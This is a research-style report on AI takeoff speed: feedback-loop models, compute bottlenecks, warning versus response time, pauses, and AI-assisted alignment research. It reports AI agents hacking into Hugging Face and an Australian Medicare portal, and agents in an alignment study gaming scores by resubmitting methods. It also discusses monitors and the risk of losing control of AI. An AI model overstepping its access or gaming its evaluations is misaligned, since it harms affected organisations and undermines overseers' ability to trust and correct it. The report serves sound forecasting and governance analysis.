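Other forecasters disagree with these results in both directions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a faster forecast with its scenario *AI 2027*, relying less on estimates of r and more on how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI. Davidson and Houlden calculate that their model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than that forecast's median. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, by contrast, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last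 more than one OOM of algorithmic progress.

### Efficiency and capability

Models with a single software factor, A, treat a large number of mediocre researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits A into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

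A software intelligence explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks very fast, but the research can't move on until people finish the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks, and total research output eventually stops keeping up with the growing difficulty of the research.

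To test the efficiency condition, Tadepalli compares growth in efficiency with growth in research staff at leading AI companies. By his central estimates, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, barely above the threshold of 1.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so the capability condition needs an indirect measure. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task longer than it. He estimates from the human completion times of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and gets a ratio of 3.45, compared with a threshold that is again 1.

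He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The 85% may be too high, since METR's tasks are tidier than most research and a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon.

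More usefully, he found that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

Tadepalli's model has two large omissions. It treats better-than-human judgement about what to research only as an efficiency gain, although in other forecasts such judgement drives much of the acceleration. It also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle to an explosion.

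### Compute for experiments

AI researchers learn what works by training models and measuring the results. If a company multiplies its automated researchers but keeps the same number of chips, each researcher has less compute to test ideas with. How much the extra researchers speed up progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In the worst case, research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and additional researchers contribute nothing.

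Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other in AI research. They fitted two versions of an equation relating research output to labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution. The historical data therefore don't settle the question.

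Davidson and Houlden assume an intermediate case in which extra labour always helps, but by less and less. If substitution is harder than that, α shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant, and k eventually turns negative. A company could then have a burst of rapid progress that ends well before software reaches its limits.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers can train a model as good as GPT-3 with a hundredth of the compute, they can run a hundred such experiments with the compute that one used to take. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little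 compute, such as fine-tuning. Researchers surveyed by the AI Futures Project said they would slow down by about 40% with a tenth of their compute.

These replies work better for some experiments than for others. Testing whether a method works in the largest models takes nearly as much compute as training one, and software gains don't reduce that requirement when a company uses them to build more capable models. According to Davidson and Houlden, rising compute hasn't allowed more of these tests either, because the largest models have grown along with it. They take this as a reason to think that a fixed stock of chips would slow progress less than it first appears.

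A harder problem is that some past software gains, such as the Transformer's, may have come partly from increases in scale. That source of improvement runs out if the number of chips stays fixed, even if each experiment needs less compute.

The median k is only 0.05, so a moderate bottleneck could determine whether progress accelerates at all, but it would have less effect on the initial speed-up. Even under the lowest assumption, software progress doubles in speed when AI takes over the research.

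### How short a cycle can get

Experiments and training also take time. A large pre-training run can take months, so a five-day doubling is hard to imagine if each doubling requires a new model. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish training in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Developers could also improve the fine-tuning of existing models, or the software around them, without a new pre-training run.

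Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. Developers had to use one extra software doubling for each halving. The share of simulations in which three years of progress happened in one year hardly changed, but the test assumes that training can keep getting shorter for as long as necessary.

Ord doubts that AI capability can become infinite in a finite time. He distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time for one trip around the feedback loop. If every generation takes six months but each multiplies capability by more than the last, the doubling time keeps falling even though the generation time is fixed. With a fixed generation time, only finitely many improvements of finite size can happen before any given date, so capability can't become infinite. It could do so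 only if generation times shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period.

The feedback equation does not show this because it treats improvement as continuous. Suppose that each generation doubles A and none can take less than a month. If k is 0.5 and the first doubling takes four months, the first five doublings take as long as they would without the minimum, and each later one takes a month. The total time for ten doublings rises only from 13 months to 16, but the tenth doubling takes a month instead of five days, which gives people much more time to react to it.

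In the rough path Ord considers likely, growth speeds up while AI shortens the research cycle, becomes a very fast exponential once the cycle can get no shorter, and levels off as software approaches its limits. Progress could still be hard to manage after it stopped accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, a company would still make ten years of progress every calendar year.

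The shape of the path also depends on the capability scale, since the same path can be exponential on one scale and linear on another, such as its logarithm. Taking the logarithm doesn't change whether the path heads towards infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But unlimited effective compute might not bring unlimited general ability. Current training methods work best where a computer can check the answer, and an AI might stop improving at other kinds of work. The assumption of a constant gain per order of magnitude could then hold for some abilities but not others.

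### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Anthropic says AI already speeds up its development of new models but can't yet design a successor on its own. The supply of chips and the number of research staff are still growing, so AI can speed up research in this way even if the feedback loop would die away without that growth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a test for whether the loop could continue by itself. They measure each link in it as an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. With people, chips and data held constant, AI progress accelerates if

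(A → progress) + (A → capability) × (capability → progress) > 1

Each bracket is one elasticity, and "progress" means the speed at which A improves. The first term measures how existing discoveries affect the search for new ones. Economists usually estimate it to be well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The second term, the contribution of better AI systems, has to make up the difference. In the notation of the feedback equation, the left side equals 1 + k.

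Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each additional point raises productivity in AI research by at least 15%. Reported productivity gains among AI engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 15 points a year, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold annual rise in productivity, but the threshold requires an eightfold one. By this estimate, the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though the effect of each point seems to be growing.

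The 9% figure depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which may be too high. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, but Todd estimates the gain at 1.6 times, which would put the loop further below the threshold. Naam's reading of OpenAI's staff data also suggests a weaker loop than benchmark trends would imply.

In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the economists who built the test, call its calibration very loose and a first draft. They say a long and rapid acceleration remains possible, since the evidence isn't overwhelming for any one bottleneck. A result above the threshold wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration either, because the elasticities can change as software improves. The loop could accelerate for several doublings and then run short of experiments or data, or it could start below the threshold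 and cross it later.

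## Advance warning: time to respond and distance in capability

Overseers need to notice a dangerous capability early enough to respond, whether or not the feedback loop sustains itself. Suppose a test shows that a model can carry out part of a cyberattack that no earlier model could. The warning time, W, is the calendar time between this first usable sign and the arrival of the full capability. The response time, R, is the calendar time overseers need to detect the sign, check it, decide what to do and act. The warning is long enough only if W is greater than R.

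Like takeoff time, warning time is a distance divided by a speed. If D is the effective-compute gap, in OOMs, between the model that gives the first sign and the model that has the dangerous capability, then

W = D / average OOMs of effective compute added per year

Suppose a warning sign appears 2 OOMs before the capability it warns of, and the response takes nine months. If developers add 1.5 OOMs a year, roughly the combined effect of fivefold growth in training compute and sixfold software progress, the warning lasts 16 months and overseers finish seven months early. If AI systems have taken over the research and add 6 OOMs a year, the same sign at the same distance gives four months of warning, and the response comes five months too late.

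By the same formula, overseers who need nine months to respond must see a warning sign at least 1.1 OOMs before the danger at the slower speed and at least 4.5 OOMs before it at the faster one. As research speeds up, they therefore need tests that can detect the beginnings of an ability in much weaker models.

The formula uses the average speed over the distance still to be covered, and nobody can measure that speed when the sign appears. In the earlier example of ten software doublings, the first OOM took nine months. Extrapolating from that pace would have given 19 months for the next two OOMs, but they took four.

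Randomness makes the forecast worse. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop in which software improvements arrive one at a time at random moments, and arrive more often as the software gets better. Even for an observer who knows every parameter of the model, the forecast's standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to the expected remaining time as the explosion approaches. With the paper's illustrative values, and improvements that each double the quality of the software, the standard deviation is about 37% of the expected remaining time, which is seven months when 19 months remain and about three weeks when two months remain. An overseer who needs three months to respond would get the forecast accurate to about three weeks too late to use it. If each improvement adds only 10%, the randomness averages out more and the standard deviation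 falls to about 14% of the expected remaining time.

Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady growth. If each improvement is 10% and the chance of either kind of error is 5%, the observer needs about 29. By then the software is 16 times better and about two thirds of the expected time to the explosion has passed. With 1% improvements, the observer needs about 130, which takes about two fifths of the expected time. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and what counts as one improvement is a modelling choice. Real overseers would probably do worse, because the imaginary observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the original rate.

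### The case for calendar time

The argument for measuring takeoff in months is short:

1. A warning helps only if people can act on it before the danger arrives.
2. People need clock time to check evidence, reach decisions, pass laws and rebuild safeguards, and this time doesn't shrink as AI software improves.
3. So the number of months between the sign and the danger determines whether the warning helps.

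A warning has to leave time to act. Whether response times stay the same is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the kind of response. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, compare biology with computer security. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defenders might keep pace.

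Law-making is closer to the vaccine case. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that governments often regulate in response to events, and need time to draft, approve and implement regulation. AI could help officials draft laws, but legislators would still have to agree on them.

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research effort stayed at the levels found in historical data and no other bottleneck appeared. A law that then took a year to pass would have been written for systems ten years behind the newest ones, measured at today's pace of progress.

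### Response times in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 suggest how long the early steps of a response take. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, between 11 and 13 July. According to Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hugging Face published a post about the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's staff found clues in their own logs on 18 and 19 July. By about 20 July, OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents and was in contact with Hugging Face. It told the public the next day. Tracing the attack took about nine days from the start of the break-in and about a week from its end. OpenAI said the news report contained several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were.

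The other incident took much longer to become public. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except the last, which comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

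| Event | Australian date, 2026 | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 19 June (18 June in the US) | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of it | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | About 19 September | 92 |
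| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

The agency confirmed the flaw within five days of the email. Most of the delay came earlier, before anyone in government could have made a decision. If effective compute grows by one OOM every eight months, developers add about a third of an OOM in 83 days. If it grows by one OOM every four weeks, they add three OOMs in that time, which is more than the whole gap in the example above.

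New laws take longer still. The Australian government announced in July, before it knew of the incident, that it would try to legislate national AI standards. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it plans to bring the standards to parliament in 2027, at least five months after the announcement. Even finding the weak points in existing systems is slow. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Home Affairs department ordered a government-wide stocktake of vulnerable systems, due in March 2027, about six months after OpenAI's email.

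These dates are evidence about response time, but they don't measure R directly. In both incidents, people discovered something that had already happened, whereas R starts with a sign of something that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so the 54 days partly reflect when the company decided to look. The prime minister called the direct consequences minor, and people might move faster if they believed a catastrophe was close. On the other hand, the public record contains only incidents that somebody found.

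New rules could also shorten some of the delays. Australia's proposed regulator could penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly. That might remove most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but none of the 54 days before the record. The two incidents suggest that delays of one to twelve weeks in detection and reporting are realistic for 2026, but they don't show how fast a well-prepared company or government could be.

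### Responses prepared in advance

The calendar argument assumes the whole response starts when the warning sign appears, but overseers can do much of the work earlier. If passing a law takes six months of a nine-month response, a government that already has the law needs only three. With four months of warning, it finishes a month early instead of five months late. Chan and colleagues accept that progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, and conclude that governments must prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in.

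*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes an approach in which companies or governments set a threshold for a dangerous capability and specify which safety measures it triggers and who must carry them out. Nobody has to predict when a model will cross the threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. They warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

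Some responses may already be in place. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare how fast AI capabilities grow with how fast people's ability to control them grows. They argue that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still be stronger than they need to be. For instance, a company that keeps its most capable models on an isolated network may not need a new safeguard each time the models get somewhat better at hacking. Slow progress can still be dangerous if the safeguards were too weak to begin with.

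People have to prepare for a danger they haven't yet seen, a drawback that the formula for W leaves out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK government's register of risks from 2008 to 2020. The plans didn't allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was, and the prepared response was ineffective. Plans for AI could fail in the same way, because the earlier overseers write them, the weaker the models they have to learn from and the greater the risk that the dangerous system behaves differently. Preparation reduces the time a response takes but makes its success depend more on the distance in capability.

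Overseers can also lengthen the warning by stopping a developer from adding effective compute. The danger gets no closer during the pause, and the slower parts of the response can go ahead. The original warning time then only has to be long enough to agree on a pause and enforce it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes one possible route to a safe outcome in which leading developers slow down together once tests reveal dangerous capabilities.

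Developers may not agree to slow down, even with plenty of time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. A limited disaster may convince everyone that the danger is greater than they thought, but each developer still wants to deploy before its rivals. If developers hold certain beliefs about their rivals, the disaster even speeds up the race. It slows them only if it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, but it is a good reason to treat W > R as necessary but not sufficient for a successful response.

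### The case for compute

The argument for measuring distance in compute starts from a different requirement:

1. A warning helps only if what overseers learn from the weaker system still holds for the stronger one.
2. Whether it holds depends on how far apart the two systems are in capability, not on how many months separate them.
3. Developers know how large a training run will be before they start it.
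4. So compute tells overseers in advance how far to trust what they have learned.

Suppose researchers have built a monitor that catches a model when it cheats on its tasks. The monitor will probably still work if the next model has 25% more effective compute (about a tenth of an OOM), whether that model arrives in two weeks or two years. If the next model has a hundred times as much, the old results provide little evidence about whether the monitor will work, however long the model takes to arrive. A long wait would give the researchers time to build a better monitor, but they could still test it only on the old model.

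In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, to be especially useful on systems that aren't yet dangerous but resemble the dangerous ones in structure and behaviour. He considers a fast takeoff worse partly because it leaves less time for this work. But the work is useful because of that resemblance, which doesn't increase just because researchers have more time.

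Small steps also matter if developers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, as OpenAI has hoped to do. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that continuous progress makes this more likely to work, even when takeoff is fairly fast, because each system then has to help make safe a successor that is only slightly more capable.

In *takes on takeoff*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao lists reasons to worry about jumps in capability. He gives most weight to the risk that safety techniques that worked before a jump may stop working after it. Research done beforehand is less likely to carry over, and success with the earlier models may give people a false sense of security. Methods in which AI systems supervise slightly smarter ones would fail if the next system were much smarter. A long wait before the jump would not by itself solve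 any of these problems.

Leo Gao's other reasons are about time. A jump may leave little time between a warning shot (a limited disaster that reveals the danger) and a final catastrophe, or there may be no warning shot at all. A jump also makes it harder to coordinate a slowdown and to know when the danger is near. His reasons therefore support both measures, although the reason that matters most to him is about distance in capability.

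Another advantage of compute is that people know some of it ahead of time. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can take three months or more, so overseers who learn its size on the first day have months before the finished model exists. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. A company could promise, for example, never to train a model with more than three times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested. Overseers who know only that the next model will come out in May can't tell how different it will be.

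### What a chip count misses

Before a run starts, developers know how many FLOP they plan to use, but they are much less sure of its effective compute. If a company makes its algorithms a hundred times as efficient between two equally large runs, effective compute rises by two OOMs, but a count of its chips or FLOP shows no change.

The compute argument would therefore be weakest during a software intelligence explosion, when overseers would need it most. Outsiders might not see a large new training run, since developers could keep improving an existing model instead. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate a large part of AI research without anyone outside knowing. Mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use of AI or don't specify what companies should report.

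Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report what share of research contributions AI systems produce and how fast algorithms become more efficient. With good figures, overseers could count software progress as well as chips when measuring the distance in capability. Outsiders would find this hard today because estimates of software progress differ widely, but a company that knows its own algorithms should do better.

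Even an exact figure for effective compute might not reveal how much a system had changed. Leo Gao describes three kinds of jump:

- Someone discovers a technique that nobody else had made work.
- A different kind of thinking, which had failed in smaller models, starts to work at a larger scale.
- A model has more of an ability it already had, and crosses a threshold beyond which its behaviour changes a lot.

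An unexpected technique could arrive without any increase in compute. When a different kind of thinking starts to work, a small increase in compute could produce a system that behaves unlike its predecessor. Leo Gao thinks it is very hard to tell in advance which of the many ideas that fail today would succeed with a few more orders of magnitude of compute. Crossing a threshold seems less bad for overseers, because the model's internal structure stays much the same and some safeguards could rely on the parts that don't change.

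OOMs of effective compute are therefore only a proxy for the difference that determines whether a safeguard still works, but they are useful for choosing how far apart to train successive models. If a developer trains models a quarter of an OOM apart and one behaves in a new way, researchers can compare it with a predecessor that is similar in most respects, whereas many things will have changed at once between models two OOMs apart.

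### Combining time with step size

The gap D measures the distance to the danger, but not how many models overseers can study before reaching it. A developer might cross 2 OOMs with eight models a quarter of an OOM apart, or in a single jump to one model. The table combines these two possibilities with the two warning times from the first example.

| Warning time | Steps | What overseers can learn | What they can do |
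|---|---|---|---|
| Long (16 months) | Small (a new model every two months) | How risks grow from model to model, and which safeguards are starting to fail | Repair safeguards between models and pass laws based on what they find |
| Long (16 months) | Large (one new model) | A great deal about the old model, but little that is sure to hold for the new one | Improve security, pass general laws, and ask for models of intermediate size |
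| Short (4 months) | Small (a new model every two weeks) | What the next model will probably be like, if they can test each one fast enough | Activate prepared measures and make developers wait between models |
| Short (4 months) | Large (one new model) | Little more than that a danger may be coming | Stop the run, or rely on restrictions already in place |

When the warning is long but capability rises in one large step, a calendar forecast can reassure people too much. Sixteen months is enough for a nine-month response, but overseers may spend that time preparing for a stronger version of the old model and then get a different kind of model. They can help most by having the developer train models of intermediate size, which divides the step into smaller ones. This uses compute and may reduce the developer's lead, so it is easier to arrange when there is no close competitor.

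A short warning with small steps has the opposite problem. Each model closely resembles the last, but if testing a model and repairing its safeguards takes a month, two more will follow before that work is done. The unfinished checks pile up, and overseers may end up with test results for a model six or seven steps behind the one in use. Small steps then help only if overseers can decide when the next one happens.

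When the warning is short and the step in capability is large, overseers can learn little and have little time to respond. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly sorts risks by urgency and by how serious the consequences could be. When urgency is high and the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it prioritizes assessing risks before deployment and being ready to intervene afterwards. For automated AI research, "deployment" has to include a company's use of its own models.

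Requiring a company to wait before using each new system for research would help most when steps are small and time is short. One version of Li and colleagues' model adds a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research, and growth is still faster than exponential. With their illustrative values, the total number of orders of magnitude gained eventually rises by about 39% in each delay period, so doubling the delay roughly doubles the time it takes to reach a distant level of capability.

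## Counting the safety work done before a danger threshold

A delay between AI systems helps only if people use it to make the next system safer. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that came out of a 2019 Machine Intelligence Research Institute summer programme, therefore proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful alignment work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence.

In one of the post's examples, the first human-level AI consists of simulated people who live in virtual environments and keep the values of the originals. A thousand researchers would need three years to do 3,000 researcher-years of alignment work, but simulations of the same people running 300 times as fast would finish in under four days. People could then stay in control of a takeoff that lasted less than a week. In a more ordinary example, AI automates most programming and makes every computer scientist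 100 times as effective.

Both examples rely on the same product:

safety work done = average rate of useful work × calendar time

As long as the rate of safety work stays the same, calendar time is a good guide to how much gets done. But if AI raises that rate enough, a three-month takeoff could allow more safety work than a three-year one.

The post suggests two sample measures, which it calls anecdotal: the number of AI safety papers published between the two milestones, and the economic output from human work over the same period. Neither would work well, because most economic output has nothing to do with alignment, and a count of papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a trivial result.

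A reader replied that nobody can predict how fast the work will go, because people often achieve far more in a crisis than they thought possible, as they did in the Second World War. The reader added that nobody knows how much work alignment needs, and concluded from these two unknowns that we should want more calendar time.

Not knowing how much work alignment needs is a problem for every measure. If overseers don't know what the safeguards require, they can't judge whether sixteen months of warning is enough, or whether 3,000 researcher-years is. Useful safety work is also harder to measure than time, because its rate is unknown and alignment research has no agreed unit. This makes it a poor basis for a law or an alarm, but it is still worth estimating. Overseers who count only months are assuming that each month will bring as much safety work as the last, and AI may change that during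 a takeoff.

### Whether AI speeds up safety work as much

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether AI models could help alignment researchers as much as they help the people building the next models. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick.

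Five AI agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. After a monitoring model checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

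The researchers scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that damaged general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden to test whether the improvement was real.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

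For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans submitted an idea without seeing its results. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the chosen method's quality. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people. The best automated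 method on deception did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

In a second test, closer to what a takeoff would require, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is good evidence that AI can speed up the search for a fix when a test for the problem exists.

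People still have to choose or build the benchmarks, check that they measure the right behaviour, and replace them when they become too easy for the models. They also have to notice failures that no benchmark covers, because the agents need a score to improve, and judge whether a higher score means a safer model. The study didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but it might have missed more determined cheating.

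Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days.

Slow steps can hold back safety work even when AI speeds up the rest. Suppose a safety project takes eight weeks of searching for a method and two weeks of human checking. If AI cuts the search to one week but the checking still takes two, the project takes three weeks instead of ten, and safety work becomes 3.3 times as fast. If capability research becomes ten times as fast over the same period, the safety work done per order of magnitude of effective compute falls by two thirds. Safety researchers are then much more productive, but less prepared for each new level of capability than they would have been without AI.

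### A pause on three measures

During a pause in AI development, the three measures of takeoff diverge because training stops while time passes, safety researchers keep working, and factories keep making chips. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, analyzed such a pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In Gan's scenario, an uninterrupted takeoff lasts 18 months and a company's compute doubles every six months. The table shows a 12-month pause at the start, after which the company resumes spending its usual share of compute on capability research.

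| Measure | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 12 months pass | The takeoff takes 11.2 months instead of 18 |
| Training compute | No OOMs added | The first run can be 4 times as large, a step of 0.6 OOMs |
| Safety work | 12 months' worth at the usual rate | 11.2 months' worth at the usual rate |

The year-long pause delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months, because the company resumes with four times the compute. If the pause stops training runs but people keep improving algorithms sixfold a year, the first step afterwards could be nearly 1.4 orders of magnitude.

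The amount of safety work depends on what the company does with its idle chips. If it moves them all from capability research to safety, Gan's formula gives 26 months' worth of ordinary safety work in 12 months. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, safety researchers learn at half their usual rate, so they do six months' worth in the same period. Calendar time and training compute are the same in both cases.

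### Whether progress catches up

Hardware overhang is the worry that chips stored up during a pause will cause a burst of progress afterward. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a hypothetical five-year ban on AI progress, after which developers can suddenly train much larger systems. Safety researchers would then have less time with each new generation of models, and society would have less time to get used to them. If we knew this would happen, it might be better not to pause.

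AI Impacts looked for similar bursts in other technologies and found almost none. Land speed records were a partial exception, but the catch-up didn't last. The US navy may have had such a burst between the world wars, though the size of a navy depends more on international politics than on technology.

A reader of AI Impacts replied that in most technologies the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, so stopping the research stops progress, but the bottleneck for AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This reply is strong because a developer can turn extra chips into a larger training run fairly directly. It makes the historical record weak evidence about AI.

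*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a second way a pause could speed up the takeoff that follows. It models capability as the sum of the logarithms of spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and assumes that takeoff begins when this sum reaches a fixed level. If a pause holds back only software, developers reach that level with more chips and less efficient algorithms than they would have without the pause. They then have more easy software improvements left to find, and more chips to run the AI researchers that look for them.

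In the model's main example, developers raise their spending towards its limit three times as fast before takeoff, which also leaves more software improvements unused. The peak speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 OOMs a year. Without the effect of the additional AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The author expects a software pause to have a similar effect, but warns that the figures are illustrative and that the model, which took 33 hours of work, could be wrong in important ways. A reader objected that the model treats the room for more spending as fixed when it actually grows with chip production, so spending more today would do more good than the model suggests.

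Some catch-up seems likely if chip production continues, but companies that can't train new models might buy fewer chips. Catch-up also depends on the rules after the pause. In Gan's scenario, a company that waits a year needs only 12.5% of its compute, instead of 50%, to develop at its original pace. If a regulator limits it to that share, every milestone arrives exactly 12 months late. The company can use the extra chips it accumulates for safety research or to serve customers.

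### The 2026 pacing models

In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed with proposals including pauses, minimum shares of compute for safety research, and a limit on each company's monthly risk. Gan modelled what such rules would achieve in four papers published that autumn.

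All four use the same description of a takeoff. It starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 and rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the company's compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ is the research productivity of its best model. Research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so halving x slows research by about 30%. Productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff, so half the progress happens in the last three months.

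Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05))

Time is in months, and s is the share of compute used for safety. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns from watching its existing models. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so putting all compute into safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

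Finally, the monthly danger of irreversibly losing control of AI is

danger = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger of using a model of that capability for a month, and the second is the danger of moving to a more capable one. Knowledge from safety research reduces both, and eight months of research at the usual rate halves the danger of every later model.

S is therefore a version of the useful-work measure, in units of protection. It defines the measure precisely, which *Redefining Fast Takeoff* did not, but the number 0.086 is derived from forecasts rather than measured. The AI Futures Project judged that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that strict risk limits would cut that chance to about 40%. Gan treated the strict limits as a 12-month pause with a fixed stock of chips and solved for the learning rate that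 would produce the 40%. The benefit of delay in these models therefore comes largely from a forecast that delay would help.

The basic model also assumes that better AI makes capability research up to ten times as fast but doesn't speed up safety research. The August study suggests this assumption is too pessimistic for problems with good tests.

### What slowing down buys

The first three rows of the table come from the single-frontier scenario. The last row comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which adds competition between three companies. The figures for safety work follow from the learning formula.

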